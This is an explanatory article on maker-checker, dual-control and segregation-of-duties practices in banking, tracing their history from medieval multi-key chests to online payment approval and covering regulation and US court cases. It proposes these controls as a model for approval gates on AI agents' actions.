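# Maker-checker and four-eyes controls in finance as precedents for approving AI agents' actions

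## What are maker-checker and four-eyes controls?

Maker-checker is a rule in banking and company finance that one person (the maker) enters a transaction and a different person (the checker) must approve it before it takes effect. Banks offer the same arrangement to their business customers as "dual approval" or "dual authorisation". Maker-checker is one application of the four-eyes principle, the general rule that two people must agree to an act; a "six-eye" rule requires three. The practice is far older than the software that now enforces it, and laws or bank supervisors require it for some acts.

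### A supplier payment from invoice to reconciliation

Suppose a hotel owes its laundry £18,400. The invoice arrives by email. An accounts clerk checks it against the order and the delivery record, then posts it to the hotel's accounting system. The laundry's bank account number is already in the supplier's master record (the standing file of its name, address and bank details), so the clerk doesn't need to copy it from the invoice.

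When the invoice falls due, the clerk signs in to the bank's website and enters the payment, which makes the clerk the maker. RBS's *A guide to the roles in Bankline* (2026), which covers the Royal Bank of Scotland's website for businesses, calls this role the "payment raiser". A payment raiser can create, edit and cancel payments and see the company's balances and statements, but cannot approve anything.

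The payment waits for a checker, such as the hotel's finance manager. South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval*, a guide for the American bank's business customers, describes this stage. The bank emails the people who may approve, and the payment appears in a list with its name and amount. Clicking on the name opens the details. If the manager declines the payment, the maker gets an email. To approve it, the manager must first confirm their identity by answering an automated call and pressing 1, replying to a text message with a code, or typing in a code from a security token. A payment that nobody approves or declines stays in the list indefinitely.

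The manager's screen shows the payment instruction but not the invoice, which is in the hotel's own system or the clerk's inbox. To check whether the hotel really owes £18,400, the manager has to open the invoice there.

According to Barclays' *With Dual Authorisation payments, can the second person (authoriser) amend the transaction*, an approver may change a payment's details, for example to correct a mistake, but another person from the business must then approve it. The approver presumably loses that right because the new version is partly their own work.

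Approval usually releases the payment, which means the bank may now send it. South Shore Bank passes a same-day wire transfer on for processing within ten minutes. RBS lets companies add a step. If a company turns on the "hold payments" setting, an approved payment is not sent until someone with the right role releases it. The payment then settles when the money moves from the hotel's bank to the laundry's. After that, the hotel cannot simply cancel the payment and has to ask for the money back.

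The last step is reconciliation. Someone other than the clerk or the manager should compare the bank statement with the hotel's ledger to find payments that do not match what the hotel intended. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, applies the same principle to banks in a chapter of its examiners' manual, *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004): staff who can sign cheques should not reconcile the accounts their bank keeps with other banks.

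How separate these people actually are depends on the website's settings. Five of the standard roles in the RBS guide relate to payments.

| Role | What the person sees | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment raiser | Balances, statements, most payments | Raise, edit and cancel payments; create templates for repeat payments |
| Payment approver | Balances, statements, most payments | Approve payments that other users raised; cannot raise any |
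| Payment controller | Balances, statements, most payments | Raise payments; approve other users' payments; release held ones |
| Admin | Settings and users, but no account information | Add users, assign roles, set limits; cannot make payments |
| Account leader | All of the above, except some confidential payments | Raise payments; approve other users' payments; add users, assign roles, set limits |

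A single account leader can both raise payments and change the amount above which payments need dual approval. Ulster Bank's *Security settings and payment limits on Bankline* (2026), written for customers of the same website, describes the remedy, "dual administration", which lets the company choose which changes to its settings need two administrators. Switching the feature off also takes two. Other banks leave similar gaps for the customer to close. In First Citizens' *Dual Approval Quick Reference Guide* (2024), the permissions include "Approve Own", which lets users approve their own transactions, and "Auto Approve", which moves a new transaction straight from entered to approved. A company that wants dual approval throughout has to remove both permissions from every user.

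### Dual control, joint custody and segregation of duties

Bankers use several terms for arrangements that involve two people, and they use them inconsistently. The FDIC tells its examiners that joint custody and dual control are "not synonymous", although people often discuss them together.

Joint custody controls physical access. Two or more people each hold part of what is needed to open a secure store, such as one of two keys or combinations, so no one can open it alone. They are equally accountable for what is inside. The FDIC's list of items to keep under joint custody includes reserve cash, unissued bank cards and the spare keys to tellers' cash boxes.

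Under dual control, one person does a piece of work and another verifies or approves it. The FDIC says the second person should confirm that the transaction was properly authorized, recorded, and settled. Maker-checker is a form of dual control in which software holds the transaction until the second person acts. The FDIC considers automated versions like this better than manual ones, provided staff use them conscientiously.

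Practitioners do not always distinguish dual control from joint custody. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* (2006), an answer to a banker's question, uses "dual control" for a vault that needs one person's key and another's combination, which the FDIC would call joint custody. The difference matters because joint custody requires both people to act together, whereas a checker receives a transaction that someone else has already prepared and can approve it without redoing any of the work.

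Segregation of duties is the wider idea of dividing a transaction among people so that nobody controls it from start to finish. In its *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asks managers to consider separating authority over a transaction, custody of the assets and the accounting for them. At the hotel, the manager authorises, the clerk records, and a third person reconciles. A company can have a checker for every payment and still lack segregation of duties, for instance if the checker also reconciles the bank account and could use the reconciliation to hide an improper payment they approved.

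### Approval limits and changes to supplier records

Few companies want two people to approve every small payment, so the software lets them set limits. Ulster Bank customers can cap single payments and the daily total, choose the amount above which two people must review a payment, and give each approver a personal limit. Bank of Scotland's *Online payment control* offers either a limit for each user, above which a second user must approve, or a rule that every payment needs two or three people.

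Setting a limit also determines which payments only one person reviews. If the hotel sets its threshold at £10,000, the £18,400 payment needs a checker, but two payments of £9,200 do not. A daily cap limits how much anyone can take out by splitting payments, but it doesn't require a second person to review them. At South Shore Bank, even a payment above the threshold skips dual approval if nobody else at the business has the right to approve it. The person who entered it may then have to answer a phone call or text message, which helps confirm their identity but doesn't add anyone else's judgement. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), a guide for Citi's business customers, therefore recommends nominating at least three approvers.

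A change to a supplier's bank details needs a second person's approval as much as a payment does. Suppose somebody altered the laundry's account number last week. The invoice is genuine, and the supplier's name and the amount are right, so a checker who compares the payment with the invoice may well find nothing wrong. The money then goes to a stranger, as does every later payment until someone notices. Fraudsters often ask for this change while posing as the supplier, which is a form of business email compromise (fraud by impersonation over email). IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, put losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025.

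The FDIC therefore wants changes to master files to require codes or terminal keys from two people. In accounting software from the German company SAP, a business can mark fields in the supplier record as sensitive. When a clerk changes one, the software blocks that supplier from the payment run, which pays due invoices in a batch, until an authorised person other than the clerk confirms the change. Coutts' *How does dual approval of payees work?* describes a similar hold at a bank, where a new or edited payee has a warning triangle beside it and can't be used until a second user approves it.

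SAP's block stops only the automatic payment run. Manual payments can still go out, as SAP explains in a support note. The new details enter the record at once, and if the second person never confirms them, the supplier stays blocked but the old details are not restored. In the cloud version, SAP does not pass sensitive fields to the screen where staff approve bank payments, so the person approving a payment cannot see the changed field there and catch an error that the check of the record missed.

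The second person also cannot judge a change by reading the request, because a fraudster may have written it carefully. NHS National Services Scotland advises staff to phone or email the supplier using the contact details already on file, never those on the request. It expects line managers to check what steps staff took before they authorise the change. The checker therefore needs to find out whether anyone contacted the supplier, and which phone number or email address they used.

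### Catching errors and deterring fraud

The FDIC gives two reasons for involving a second person. One person's work verifies the accuracy of another's, and the possibility of fraud "diminishes considerably". The same approval serves both purposes, but they rest on different assumptions about the approver.

To catch honest errors, a checker must be competent and attentive. The manager has to know what a correct payment looks like, have the means to compare, and take the time to do it. The manager's loyalty to the clerk hardly matters, because even a close friend will point out that the clerk has typed £184,000 instead of £18,400, and may be more willing to do so.

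A checker must be independent to deter fraud. A clerk who wants to pay an invented supplier must be unable to count on the manager's help, so a manager who is the clerk's close friend weakens the control, however observant that manager is. The FDIC acknowledges that collusion defeats joint custody even when everyone guards their keys, and GAO acknowledges that it also defeats segregation of duties. An independent checker need not be especially good at the job to have some effect, because the clerk cannot know which payments the manager will read closely, but the effect lasts only until the clerk works out that the manager reads none of them.

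Attacks from outside call for both qualities. Kayhan lists two such attacks, scams that trick an employee and stolen passwords. In a scam, the maker is honest but mistaken, and the checker helps only by judging the request afresh instead of trusting that the maker has done so. Ulster Bank warns users of dual control, "Don't rely on the other people in the process." Protection against a stolen password depends on technical independence. A thief with the clerk's login still needs the manager's, which is a real obstacle if the manager approves from a separate device but only a slight one if both passwords are in the same desk drawer.

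### Preventive and detective controls

Maker-checker is a preventive control because it acts before the money leaves. Reconciliation is a detective control, which finds an unwanted event afterwards so that someone can correct it. The main difference, according to GAO, is timing, and many techniques can serve either purpose. For example, an agency can compare a list of payees with a register of deaths before or after it pays.

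If the manager catches the clerk's £184,000, no money has moved. If the hotel finds the error in the next morning's reconciliation, it has to ask for £165,600 back. A laundry will probably return the money if it wants to keep the contract, but a thief won't. The value of a detective control therefore depends on how quickly someone can act on what it finds. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally more cost-efficient, and to strengthen and speed up detective controls where prevention is not feasible.

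The FDIC wants bank officers and employees to take at least two consecutive weeks' holiday a year as a detective control. To sustain a large embezzlement, an embezzler usually has to be at work every day to alter records and answer awkward questions from customers. The holiday has little benefit as a control unless someone else takes over the absent person's duties.

### AI agents and approval gates

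An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software tools, for example by sending a payment, instead of only giving answers. An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until an authorised approver permits its next action.

In the hotel's accounts office, such an agent could be the maker and the finance manager the checker. The agent reads the laundry's invoice, compares it with the order and fills in the payment. The software then holds the payment until the manager approves or declines it. An approval limit becomes a rule about which of the agent's actions need a person's approval and which go ahead without review. The agent's standing instructions and permissions are the counterpart of the supplier's master record, and a single change to them can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

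## How did dual control get from locked chests to payment software?

In medieval dual control, the second person held a key. Later, the second person in churches, treasuries and banks also signed orders, added up the same figures or retyped the same data. Today that person mostly clicks a button. The second person's control shifted from a store of money to the records of it and the instructions to pay it. The early dates are fairly secure because the orders survive. It is much less certain that each method grew out of the one before, and banks have used several side by side.

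### Chests with several keyholders

In May 1166 Henry II of England ordered a tax on income and movable goods to help the Christians in the Holy Land. Every cathedral and village church was to have a trunk for the money. People were to count up what they owned, swear an oath and put in their own share, which was twopence in the pound in the first year and a penny in each of the next four. The trunk had three keys, one kept by the priest and the others by two trusted men of the parish. Scripta, a database of medieval charters at the University of Caen, reproduces the Latin text of the order.

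These keyholders controlled only the removal of the money. Nobody compared what a farmer put in with what he owned, so Henry relied on the oath and the threat of excommunication. To protect the money after it left the trunk, he told the collectors to carry it to the bishop's seat accompanied by other lawful witnesses.

Some modern accounts, including Sycamore's *Church Chests*, give one of Henry's keys to the bishop, but the Latin text mentions no bishop's key. Sycamore also describes the order as a penance for the murder of Thomas Becket, who died in 1170, after the order was given. Pickvance (2020), in *Regional Differences in Medieval Chest Construction*, traces the combination of bishop, priest and layman as keyholders to a similar order by Pope Innocent III in 1199. He also warns that three locks on a surviving chest don't prove that its makers were obeying either order, because three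 locks later became common in churches and other institutions.

In 1194 royal officials in England used a chest with three locks to protect loan contracts. Their rules, translated in Medieval Sourcebook's *Concerning Loans From The Jews*, required Jewish lenders to have each contract written out in two matching parts. The lender kept the part with the borrower's seal, and the other went into the chest. Two Christians shared one key, two Jews shared another, and clerks working for two royal officials had the third. Medieval Sourcebook's *English Jewry is Organised*, another translation, attributes the system partly to the massacres of Jews in 1189–90 and partly to the Crown's financial interest in the loans. The groups holding the keys had different interests and little reason to help one another cheat.

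The appointed officials, or most of them if some were absent, also had to be present whenever anyone made a contract, paid a lender or altered a document. The Christians, the Jews and the keeper of the rolls each had their own list of payments, so a forger would have had to change several lists. The majority rule let business continue when somebody was away, although opening the chest presumably still took all three keys.

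Town governments and colleges used similar chests. Medieval London's *Guildhall Common Chest* describes one from about 1427 that stored the City of London's documents and seals. It had six padlocks and six keyholes with six different keys. It is uncertain who held those keys. Queens' College's *Ironbound chest* describes a late fifteenth-century chest in Cambridge with fittings for three padlocks. Three senior members of a college would typically each have kept one key and met at the chest to open it, but this particular chest may have been used differently.

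The keyholders of a chest in Ickham, Kent, are better documented. Pickvance's *A Study of Medieval Iron-Bound 'Domed Standard' Chests in Kent* quotes the 1393 deed by which John Denys founded a chantry there, an endowment that paid a priest to say masses. The churchwardens, the lay officers of the parish, looked after the chest with the chantry's books, vestments and title deeds. The chest had two different locks, and Denys reserved one key for himself and his heirs, so the wardens could not open it alone.

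In Spain's American colonies, the keyholders also had separate jobs. According to *Real Hacienda*, an encyclopedia article on the royal treasury, in the larger districts an accountant kept the books and certified every transaction, while a treasurer collected taxes and made payments. Each held one of the three keys to the strongbox. The treasurer could not reach the money without the accountant, so the system combined joint custody with segregation of duties.

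### The parish chests of Tudor England

In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's chief minister, ordered every parish to record its weddings, christenings and burials in a book and keep the book in a coffer with two locks. The order, reproduced in Tudor Treasures' *Thomas Cromwell and the Parish Registry*, gave one key to the parson and the other to the churchwardens.

Elizabeth I's government repeated the rule in 1559, and Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Injunctions of 1559* (1998) has the full text. Every Sunday the clergyman had to take the book out and write up the week's entries in front of at least one warden, or face a fine of 3s. 4d. Anyone who wanted to alter the book later needed both keys.

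The same injunctions required a strong chest for gifts to the poor, with a hole in the top and three keys. The clergyman kept one key, and the churchwardens, or two other honest men whom the parish appointed each year, kept the others. Northampton Museums' *Parish chest*, about a surviving example from West Haddon, lists slightly different keyholders: the clergyman, one churchwarden and a trusted member of the community.

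As well as requiring locks, Elizabeth's government made the keyholders hand out the money in front of the whole parish or six of its members. These witnesses could see who received the money, but they could not know how much had been in the chest unless they had also watched the keyholders empty it.

Some parishes ignored the rules. In Henry VIII's reign, a complaint from Kent accused William Quilter, churchwarden of Staple, of failing to provide the two-lock chest for the register. Church authorities were still asking about chests a century later. A 1635 list of inspection questions, hosted by Fordham University, includes one on whether the church had a strong alms chest with three locks and keys.

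The keyholders of a chest with several locks normally had to open it together. They knew one another by sight, and each could watch what the others took out. That protection disappeared if one of them lent out his key. The locks also left no record of who had opened the chest or when, so a parish or treasury that wanted one had to write it separately.

### Vault combinations and time locks

Banks applied the same idea to vaults, often using combinations instead of keys. *Bank Vault Anatomy*, a guide to vaults from the early 1900s, shows doors with two combination locks for "dual custody". One is the 44-ton door that the Dominion Bank installed in Toronto in 1914.

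A custodian may notice a missing key, but still has the combination after someone else learns it. The engineer Frederick S. Holmes designed an enclosed viewer for vault doors with combination locks, so that only the person turning the knob could see the dial. It was meant to stop anyone from reading the numbers over that person's shoulder. It would also have stopped one custodian from learning the other's combination and opening the vault alone.

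Many vaults also had a time lock, a nineteenth-century clockwork device. Before closing the door, staff wound its clocks for the hours the vault was to stay shut. Until one of the clocks ran down, a bar blocked the bolts, and even the right combinations would not open the door. Robbers who seized both custodians at midnight therefore could not open the vault until morning.

The time lock delayed the vault's opening but did not require another person to take part. It could frustrate a robber at night, but it did not restrain two dishonest custodians during business hours. The guide quotes a 1920 article about the Rhode Island Hospital Trust Company that shows the time lock working separately from the combination locks. A clerk accidentally shut in the vault could press a button to release the time lock and then telephone the bank's officers, who still had to work the combination locks from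 outside.

### Countersigned cheques

A vault protects cash, but it can't stop someone from withdrawing a company's money by cheque. Some companies therefore told their banks to honour a cheque only if two authorised people had signed it. It is uncertain when businesses began to do this and whether they got the idea from shared keys.

Countersigning gave the second person control over individual payment instructions rather than the stored money. A keyholder who helped open a chest might not know what the money was for. Someone countersigning a cheque could read the payee's name and the amount, and could refuse that payment without blocking access to the rest of the money. The signature also left a lasting record of who had agreed.

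In exchange, the two people no longer had to meet. The second could sign hours later in another office, or sign a pile of cheques without looking at the invoices. A director about to go on holiday could sign a book of blank cheques, which left the other signer free to fill in any name and amount.

The arrangement also depended on the bank comparing the signatures with its records. *Modern Banking Methods* (Bordwell, 1913), written by the chief clerk of the First National Bank of San Francisco, describes this daily routine at a large American bank. Tellers listed the cheques and sent them in bundles to the paying tellers, who verified the signatures before the cheques went to the bookkeepers.

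Blank cheques needed protection too. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* still calls for banks to number such documents in sequence and to keep unissued ones under joint custody or dual control. Someone with no part in that work should monitor the numbers, so that a missing cheque shows up as a gap in the sequence.

### Internal check in the bookkeeping department

Early auditors used "internal check" to mean arranging office work so that one clerk's ordinary duties test the accuracy of another's. Both clerks separately record the same transactions, and a mistake by either shows up when the records disagree. The second clerk does not approve anything.

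Bordwell explains how this worked in a bank with a few bookkeepers. The tellers listed every cheque and deposit slip on large sheets with an adding machine, then passed the papers to the bookkeepers, who listed the cheques again. The bookkeepers' grand total for the day had to equal the tellers' total. If it did not, the bookkeepers swapped cheques with one another and listed them again. If that failed, somebody had to compare the two sets of lists item by item. Bordwell says a bank could assign this tedious job, as a penalty, to whoever had caused the previous search.

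The second clerk worked from the original cheque and could not simply accept the teller's figure. The papers also formed what auditors now call an audit trail, because staff could trace a cheque from a teller's sheet to the customer's account or back. Bordwell's bank filed the daily sheets by date in its auditing department.

Matching totals showed only that two clerks had listed the same amounts. A bookkeeper could still have charged a cheque to the wrong customer, and a well-forged cheque would balance if both clerks copied the amount correctly. The comparison also came at the end of the day, when a teller might already have paid out the cash, so it was a detective control.

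Internal check also needed enough staff. In the smallest banks, Bordwell writes, a single employee lists the items as teller and then "gives them to himself acting as bookkeeper". Bordwell omits one of the duplicate lists there because it would serve no useful purpose. In large banks, a fast bookkeeper had to wait for everybody else's totals and so had no reason to be fast. Bordwell therefore recommended a separate department to sort the cheques and prove the totals. It worked in batches of at most four hundred cheques, which presumably made errors easier to find. A San Francisco bank had tried such a department in 1908 but abandoned it because its adding machines were old and staff would not cooperate.

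### The punched-card verifier

Punched cards let a machine compare two people's work. For much of the twentieth century, organisations fed data into their machines on cards with 80 columns of holes. One operator typed a document's contents on a keypunch, which made the holes. A second operator put the card into a verifier and typed the same data again, and the verifier compared each keystroke with the card. If everything matched, it cut a small notch in the card's right edge.

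IBM sold its 056 and 059 verifiers as companions to two of its keypunches. Its later 129 model could both punch and verify cards. When a keystroke didn't match the card during verification on the 129, the operator could retype it in case the keystroke was the mistake. If the card was wrong, the operator fed in a blank one and the machine punched a corrected version.

Suppose the hotel's bank had put the laundry's £18,400 on a card and the first operator had typed £184,000. The second operator, working from the same invoice, would have typed £18,400, and the verifier would have stopped. The second operator didn't need to be suspicious or even see the first figure. They also couldn't pass the card without doing the work, because the card got its notch only if they typed the data.

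The verifier was much less useful against other mistakes. Two operators could misread the same smudged digit, and both would copy a forged invoice as written. The second operator checked only the typing and usually had no say in whether the hotel should pay.

The manager who approves a payment on a screen is in nearly the reverse position. He or she can refuse the payment and may know whether the laundry did the work. But the screen already shows £184,000, and the manager will catch the error only by knowing the right amount or looking it up. Comparing the amounts is again a person's job, and the manager can click to approve without doing it. Some banks make the approver type a security code, but the code has nothing to do with the amount. Researchers have measured how re-keying compares with checking by eye.

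Software could combine re-keying with approval by hiding the amount and asking the manager to type it from the invoice. It is unclear how often banks replaced re-keying with on-screen approval. The approval screen may derive more from the countersigned cheque than from the punched-card verifier, because data-entry staff verified cards while supervisors approved payments.

### Terminals, supervisor codes and approval screens

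When bank clerks began entering transactions at computer terminals, the software could hold a transaction until a second person acted. The December 2004 edition of the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* shows old and new methods in use together. It lists electronic banking terminals and the night depository among the things to keep under joint custody. The two people who must act on a change to a master file can use either codes or terminal keys.

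A key for a terminal worked much like a key for a chest. The supervisor presumably had to walk over to use it and could look at the clerk's screen while there. A code or password made the visit unnecessary, because a busy supervisor could tell it to the clerk. The system would then record two people's agreement to transactions that only one had seen.

Software also made the control more selective. A lock on a chest protects everything inside equally, but banks can put what the FDIC calls "supervisory holds" on particular accounts, and removing a hold takes two people. Banks normally put them on dormant accounts, accounts that serve as collateral, and accounts with large uncleared deposits. A dormant account is an obvious target for a dishonest employee because its owner is not watching it.

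The FDIC also expected the system to print an exception report whenever someone added or removed a hold, or completed a transaction that needed a supervisor's approval. A designated person who had taken no part in the transaction was to review the report and could find improper approvals, including those a clerk had made with a borrowed code.

The FDIC prefers automated dual control to dual control done by hand, provided staff use it conscientiously. This is a professional judgement, and the FDIC's manual gives no error rates or fraud losses to support it. It is plausible that software enforces the rule more reliably, since it requires the second code even when the bank is busy. But the FDIC's condition also requires the supervisor to read the transaction, which software cannot enforce.

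Computers also created a new group of insiders: data centre employees who could bypass the approval screen by correcting records directly. The FDIC therefore said that these employees should not start transactions or correct data unless the bank could not otherwise finish its processing in reasonable time. In those cases, managers at both the data centre and the bank had to approve what they did.

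Approval workflows took the idea further by giving each transaction a status, such as "entered" or "approved", and passing it to anyone with the right role. Banks use them in core banking software, which holds customers' accounts, and companies use them in treasury software, which manages their cash and payments. It is unclear which kind of software had them first or how much the suppliers copied from one another. Online banking extended the method to banks' customers, so the hotel's clerk and manager became maker and checker on the bank's system. Workflow software can also replace the approver with a rule, and banks now process many payments without anyone's approval.

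Remote approval is convenient and has some value as a control. The hotel's manager can approve the laundry's payment from an airport, and the system records the time and the user's name. A company can also choose a checker in another city who hardly knows the maker, which makes collusion harder.

But the manager at the airport cannot see the invoice on the clerk's desk or overhear the odd phone call that prompted the payment. Tudor churchwardens recognised their parson when he arrived with his key, but the bank cannot see the manager and has to infer who is approving from a password and perhaps a code. Its log shows which user's login approved the payment. The entry looks the same if a thief or an obliging colleague used that login, or if the manager approved the payment without opening it.

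## When do law and supervisors require a second approver?

Very few laws require a second person to approve a payment. Usually the law requires a bank to have adequate controls, the bank decides where it needs a second person, and supervisors judge whether the controls are adequate. Payment networks also set conditions for their users, and contracts between banks and customers help settle who bears the loss if a thief gets past the controls. The hotel's finance manager probably checks the £18,400 laundry payment because the hotel chose that setting on the bank's website, not because a law requires it.

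### Two directors for every EU bank

The EU has a binding four-eyes rule for banks, but it concerns who runs them. Under the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, supervisors may license a bank only if at least two people effectively direct its business.

The directive does not require both directors to approve any particular payment. A bank could comply and still let one clerk send out millions, although its supervisor would probably object on other grounds. The term "four-eyes principle" is used both for this rule and for second approval of transactions, so a bank that claims to follow it may mean only that it has two directors.

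### Two votes on a German loan

Germany has a rule much closer to maker-checker, but it applies to lending. It appears in *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), or MaRisk, the "minimum requirements for risk management" from BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. MaRisk is a circular, not a statute, and in it BaFin explains what it expects of banks under the German Banking Act. The current version took effect on 30 June 2026 and does not cover the largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly.

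Depending on a loan's type, size, complexity and risk, the decision to grant it needs two votes in favour, one from the front office, which brings in the business, and one from the back office. The two departments must have separate managers all the way up to the board, including when someone covers for an absent colleague. If a committee decides, its voting rules must prevent the other members from outvoting the back office. If the two votes differ, the bank must refuse the loan or pass the decision to a higher level.

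According to BaFin, the back office, which casts the second vote, must check that the decision is understandable and defensible, but it need not repeat the front office's work. The check includes asking whether the front office's case is convincing and whether the amount and form of the loan are justifiable. The person voting must have access to all the important loan documents. The hotel's manager, who sees a payment instruction but no invoice, has less information.

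Several kinds of loan need only one vote. Each bank decides which loans carry too little risk to need a second vote, and BaFin expects that standardised lending to ordinary customers will usually qualify. A development bank often needs only one vote of its own when the customer's regular bank proposed the loan, but if the loan is risky, that vote must come from someone independent of sales.

Very small banks, with average total assets of up to €1 billion, can do without the two votes if their directors personally handle and decide the risky loans. According to the accounting firm PwC, a bank could previously drop the separation between the two departments only if it had a loan book of up to €100 million, just two directors and a simple lending business. BaFin says in its letter introducing the new version that it wanted simpler rules based more on principles and has not lowered its general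 standard. Still, it seems to have become easier for some small banks to avoid a second vote.

A director may also have authority to grant loans alone up to a certain limit. The bank must still collect both votes if the risk calls for them, but the director can overrule them, including a "no" from the back office. The bank must then highlight the decision in its risk report.

### What bank examiners look for

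The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from around the world, gives more general advice. Its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) is a guideline for supervisors, and the Committee has no power to bind banks directly. The principles call for approvals and authorisations, reconciliation and a suitable segregation of duties, but they do not prescribe a second approver for every transaction. How a bank applies them depends on the nature, complexity and risks of its business. The Committee still cites the paper in the current version of its core principles for bank supervision, which appears in Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024).

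American banks must meet a similarly broad standard. They need internal controls that suit their size, complexity and risks, and examiners judge whether they have them. The FDIC's older manual, with its detailed advice on vaults, master files and dormant accounts, shows what examiners have in mind. The FDIC's more recent *Management and Internal Control Evaluation* (2025) instructs examiners to consider a bank's "joint custody, dual control, and separation-of-duty arrangements". This is one line in a list of about fifty procedures, and the FDIC does not expect examiners to carry out all of them at every bank.

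An examiner's criticism can still lead to a binding order. The Federal Reserve's *Commercial Bank Examination Manual* (2021) distinguishes informal actions, such as a memorandum of understanding, from formal ones, such as a cease-and-desist order. Supervisors normally use formal actions for serious problems. If they found that one employee could send large wires alone, they might first ask the bank to correct this and later order it to. That bank would then have to use dual control, even though no general rule had required it.

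The FFIEC, a council of US federal agencies that coordinates bank examinations, also publishes guidance on how banks should confirm who is using their systems. The current version, *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2021), recommends several layers of protection, so that one can make up for a weakness in another. The FFIEC considers a password alone inadequate for high-risk transactions and suggests multifactor authentication, which combines different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a device.

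Multifactor authentication does not stop a dishonest clerk, because the clerk has both the password and the device. The FFIEC states that the guidance imposes no new regulatory requirements, but judges have used an earlier version to decide whether a bank's security was reasonable.

### Swift's rules for its users

Swift, which runs the network banks use to send one another payment messages, sets security rules for everyone on the network, though it is not a bank supervisor. The consultancy Elevate Consult counts 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls for 2026. Users must show through an independent assessment each year that they comply, according to *Update to the SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework* (2025) by usd, a firm that carries out such assessments.

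One group of mandatory controls, "Manage Identities and Separate Privileges", includes control 5.1, which Open Security Architecture's *SWIFT CSCF* maps to segregation of duties.

Another control, 2.9, deals with the payments themselves. Banks must have some means of keeping outgoing payments within the bounds of their normal business. The compliance service Securitm reproduces the 2022 wording, in which Swift suggests several methods:

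- restricting payments outside business hours
- restricting payments above normal amounts
- reconciling payments during or at the end of the day
- looking for unusual amounts, recipients or currencies

Swift's rules are mandatory, but they do not require a second approver for every payment. A bank can meet control 2.9 by holding payments above a set limit for another person to approve, by using other methods such as reconciliation, or by combining methods. Swift warns that its suggestions are not an audit checklist.

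### Who bears the loss under Article 4A

A bank's business customers often face the question of a second approver only after a theft. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, determines who bears the loss when someone makes an unauthorized payment from a company's account. A separate federal law covers consumers' electronic payments. Two federal appeals court rulings show how Article 4A treats security procedures: the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) and the Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014).

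By default, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment. It can avoid this by proving that the customer authorised the payment, but that is difficult when all it received was a message on a screen. It can also pass the loss to the customer if the two had agreed a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it, acted in good faith and obeyed any written instructions from the customer. The loss stays with the bank, however, if the customer can prove that the thief got neither access nor information from the customer's staff or systems.

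A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable. The judge considers what the customer wanted, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, what else the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A bank does not have to provide the best security available.

If a bank offers a reasonable procedure that suits the customer, but the customer prefers a weaker one and agrees in writing to be bound by payments made under it, the law treats the weaker procedure as reasonable too. Offering dual control can therefore protect a bank from liability even if the customer refuses it.

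### Choice Escrow: the customer refused dual control

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until property sales closed and then wired it to the sellers. Two of its employees could send wires through BancorpSouth's website. The bank used passwords and software that recognised the employees' computers. It also offered dual control and a daily limit on transfers. Choice declined both and signed a waiver of dual control.

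In November 2009 Jim Payne, a director at Choice, received a warning about thieves who stole passwords and sent money abroad. He asked the bank whether it could limit foreign wires. The bank said it could not block only foreign wires and again recommended dual control. Payne replied that a colleague was often alone in the office, so dual control would be difficult "unless we all shared pass words".

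On 17 March 2010, a thief sent $440,000 from Choice's account to a bank in Cyprus. A virus had given the thief an employee's password and a way to imitate her computer. Attempts to recover the money failed, and Choice sued.

The Eighth Circuit decided that Choice must bear the loss. BancorpSouth's passwords and computer recognition followed the supervisors' 2005 guidance, but criminals had since learned to get past both, and the court accepted that these measures might not have been enough by 2010. Dual control made up for this weakness because a thief would have needed a second employee's login, and the judges thought it unlikely that two people at one company would fall for the same scam. A failed attempt would also have left an unexpected payment waiting for approval, which would have alerted the company.

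The court offered no data on how often two colleagues fall for the same scam. If Choice had accepted dual control but shared passwords, as Payne's email hinted, the thief might have gotten both logins from one infected computer.

Payne's practical objection did not persuade the judges. The colleague he mentioned was not authorised to send wires even without dual control. One employee could enter a payment in the morning and another approve it in the afternoon. Choice usually knew the dates of property sales in advance, and it could have authorised more staff if it sometimes needed to act quickly.

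The court also rejected Choice's argument that a reasonable bank would have a person review every payment for anything odd. BancorpSouth made tens of thousands of wire transfers and had about 400,000 customers with checking accounts. Choice's payments ranged from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand with no clear pattern, and some were larger than the stolen sum. The stolen payment was labeled "invoice:equipment", which was strange for an escrow company, but the judges did not expect the bank's staff to remember what business every customer was in.

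Choice had already lost $440,000, and its contract exposed it to a further claim. It had agreed to cover some of the bank's costs, including legal fees. A lower court dismissed the bank's claim for those fees, but the Eighth Circuit revived it.

### Patco: the bank ignored its own warnings

Patco Construction, a small builder in Maine, used online banking mainly to pay wages. It sent these payments on Fridays from the same office computers, and the largest was $36,634.74. Over seven days in May 2009, thieves who had an employee's password and the answers to her security questions made six withdrawals totalling $588,851.26. Ocean Bank, owned by People's United, blocked or recovered $243,406.83, leaving $345,444.43 missing.

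The bank's software gave each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000, and anything above 750 counted as high risk. Patco's payments normally scored between 10 and 214. The first theft, of $56,594, scored 790, but nobody at the bank looked at the scores or called Patco. A high score only triggered the security questions, which the thieves could answer.

Patco discovered the thefts by luck. Some of the money came back because the thieves had entered invalid account numbers, and the bank mailed a notice of the returned payments to one of Patco's owners, who received it six days after the first withdrawal.

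An earlier change had also made the questions less secure. The bank originally asked the questions for every transaction above $100,000, but in June 2008 it lowered the threshold to $1, so Patco's staff had to type the answers every time they made a payment. This gave criminals many more chances to capture the answers with a keylogger, a hidden program that records what someone types.

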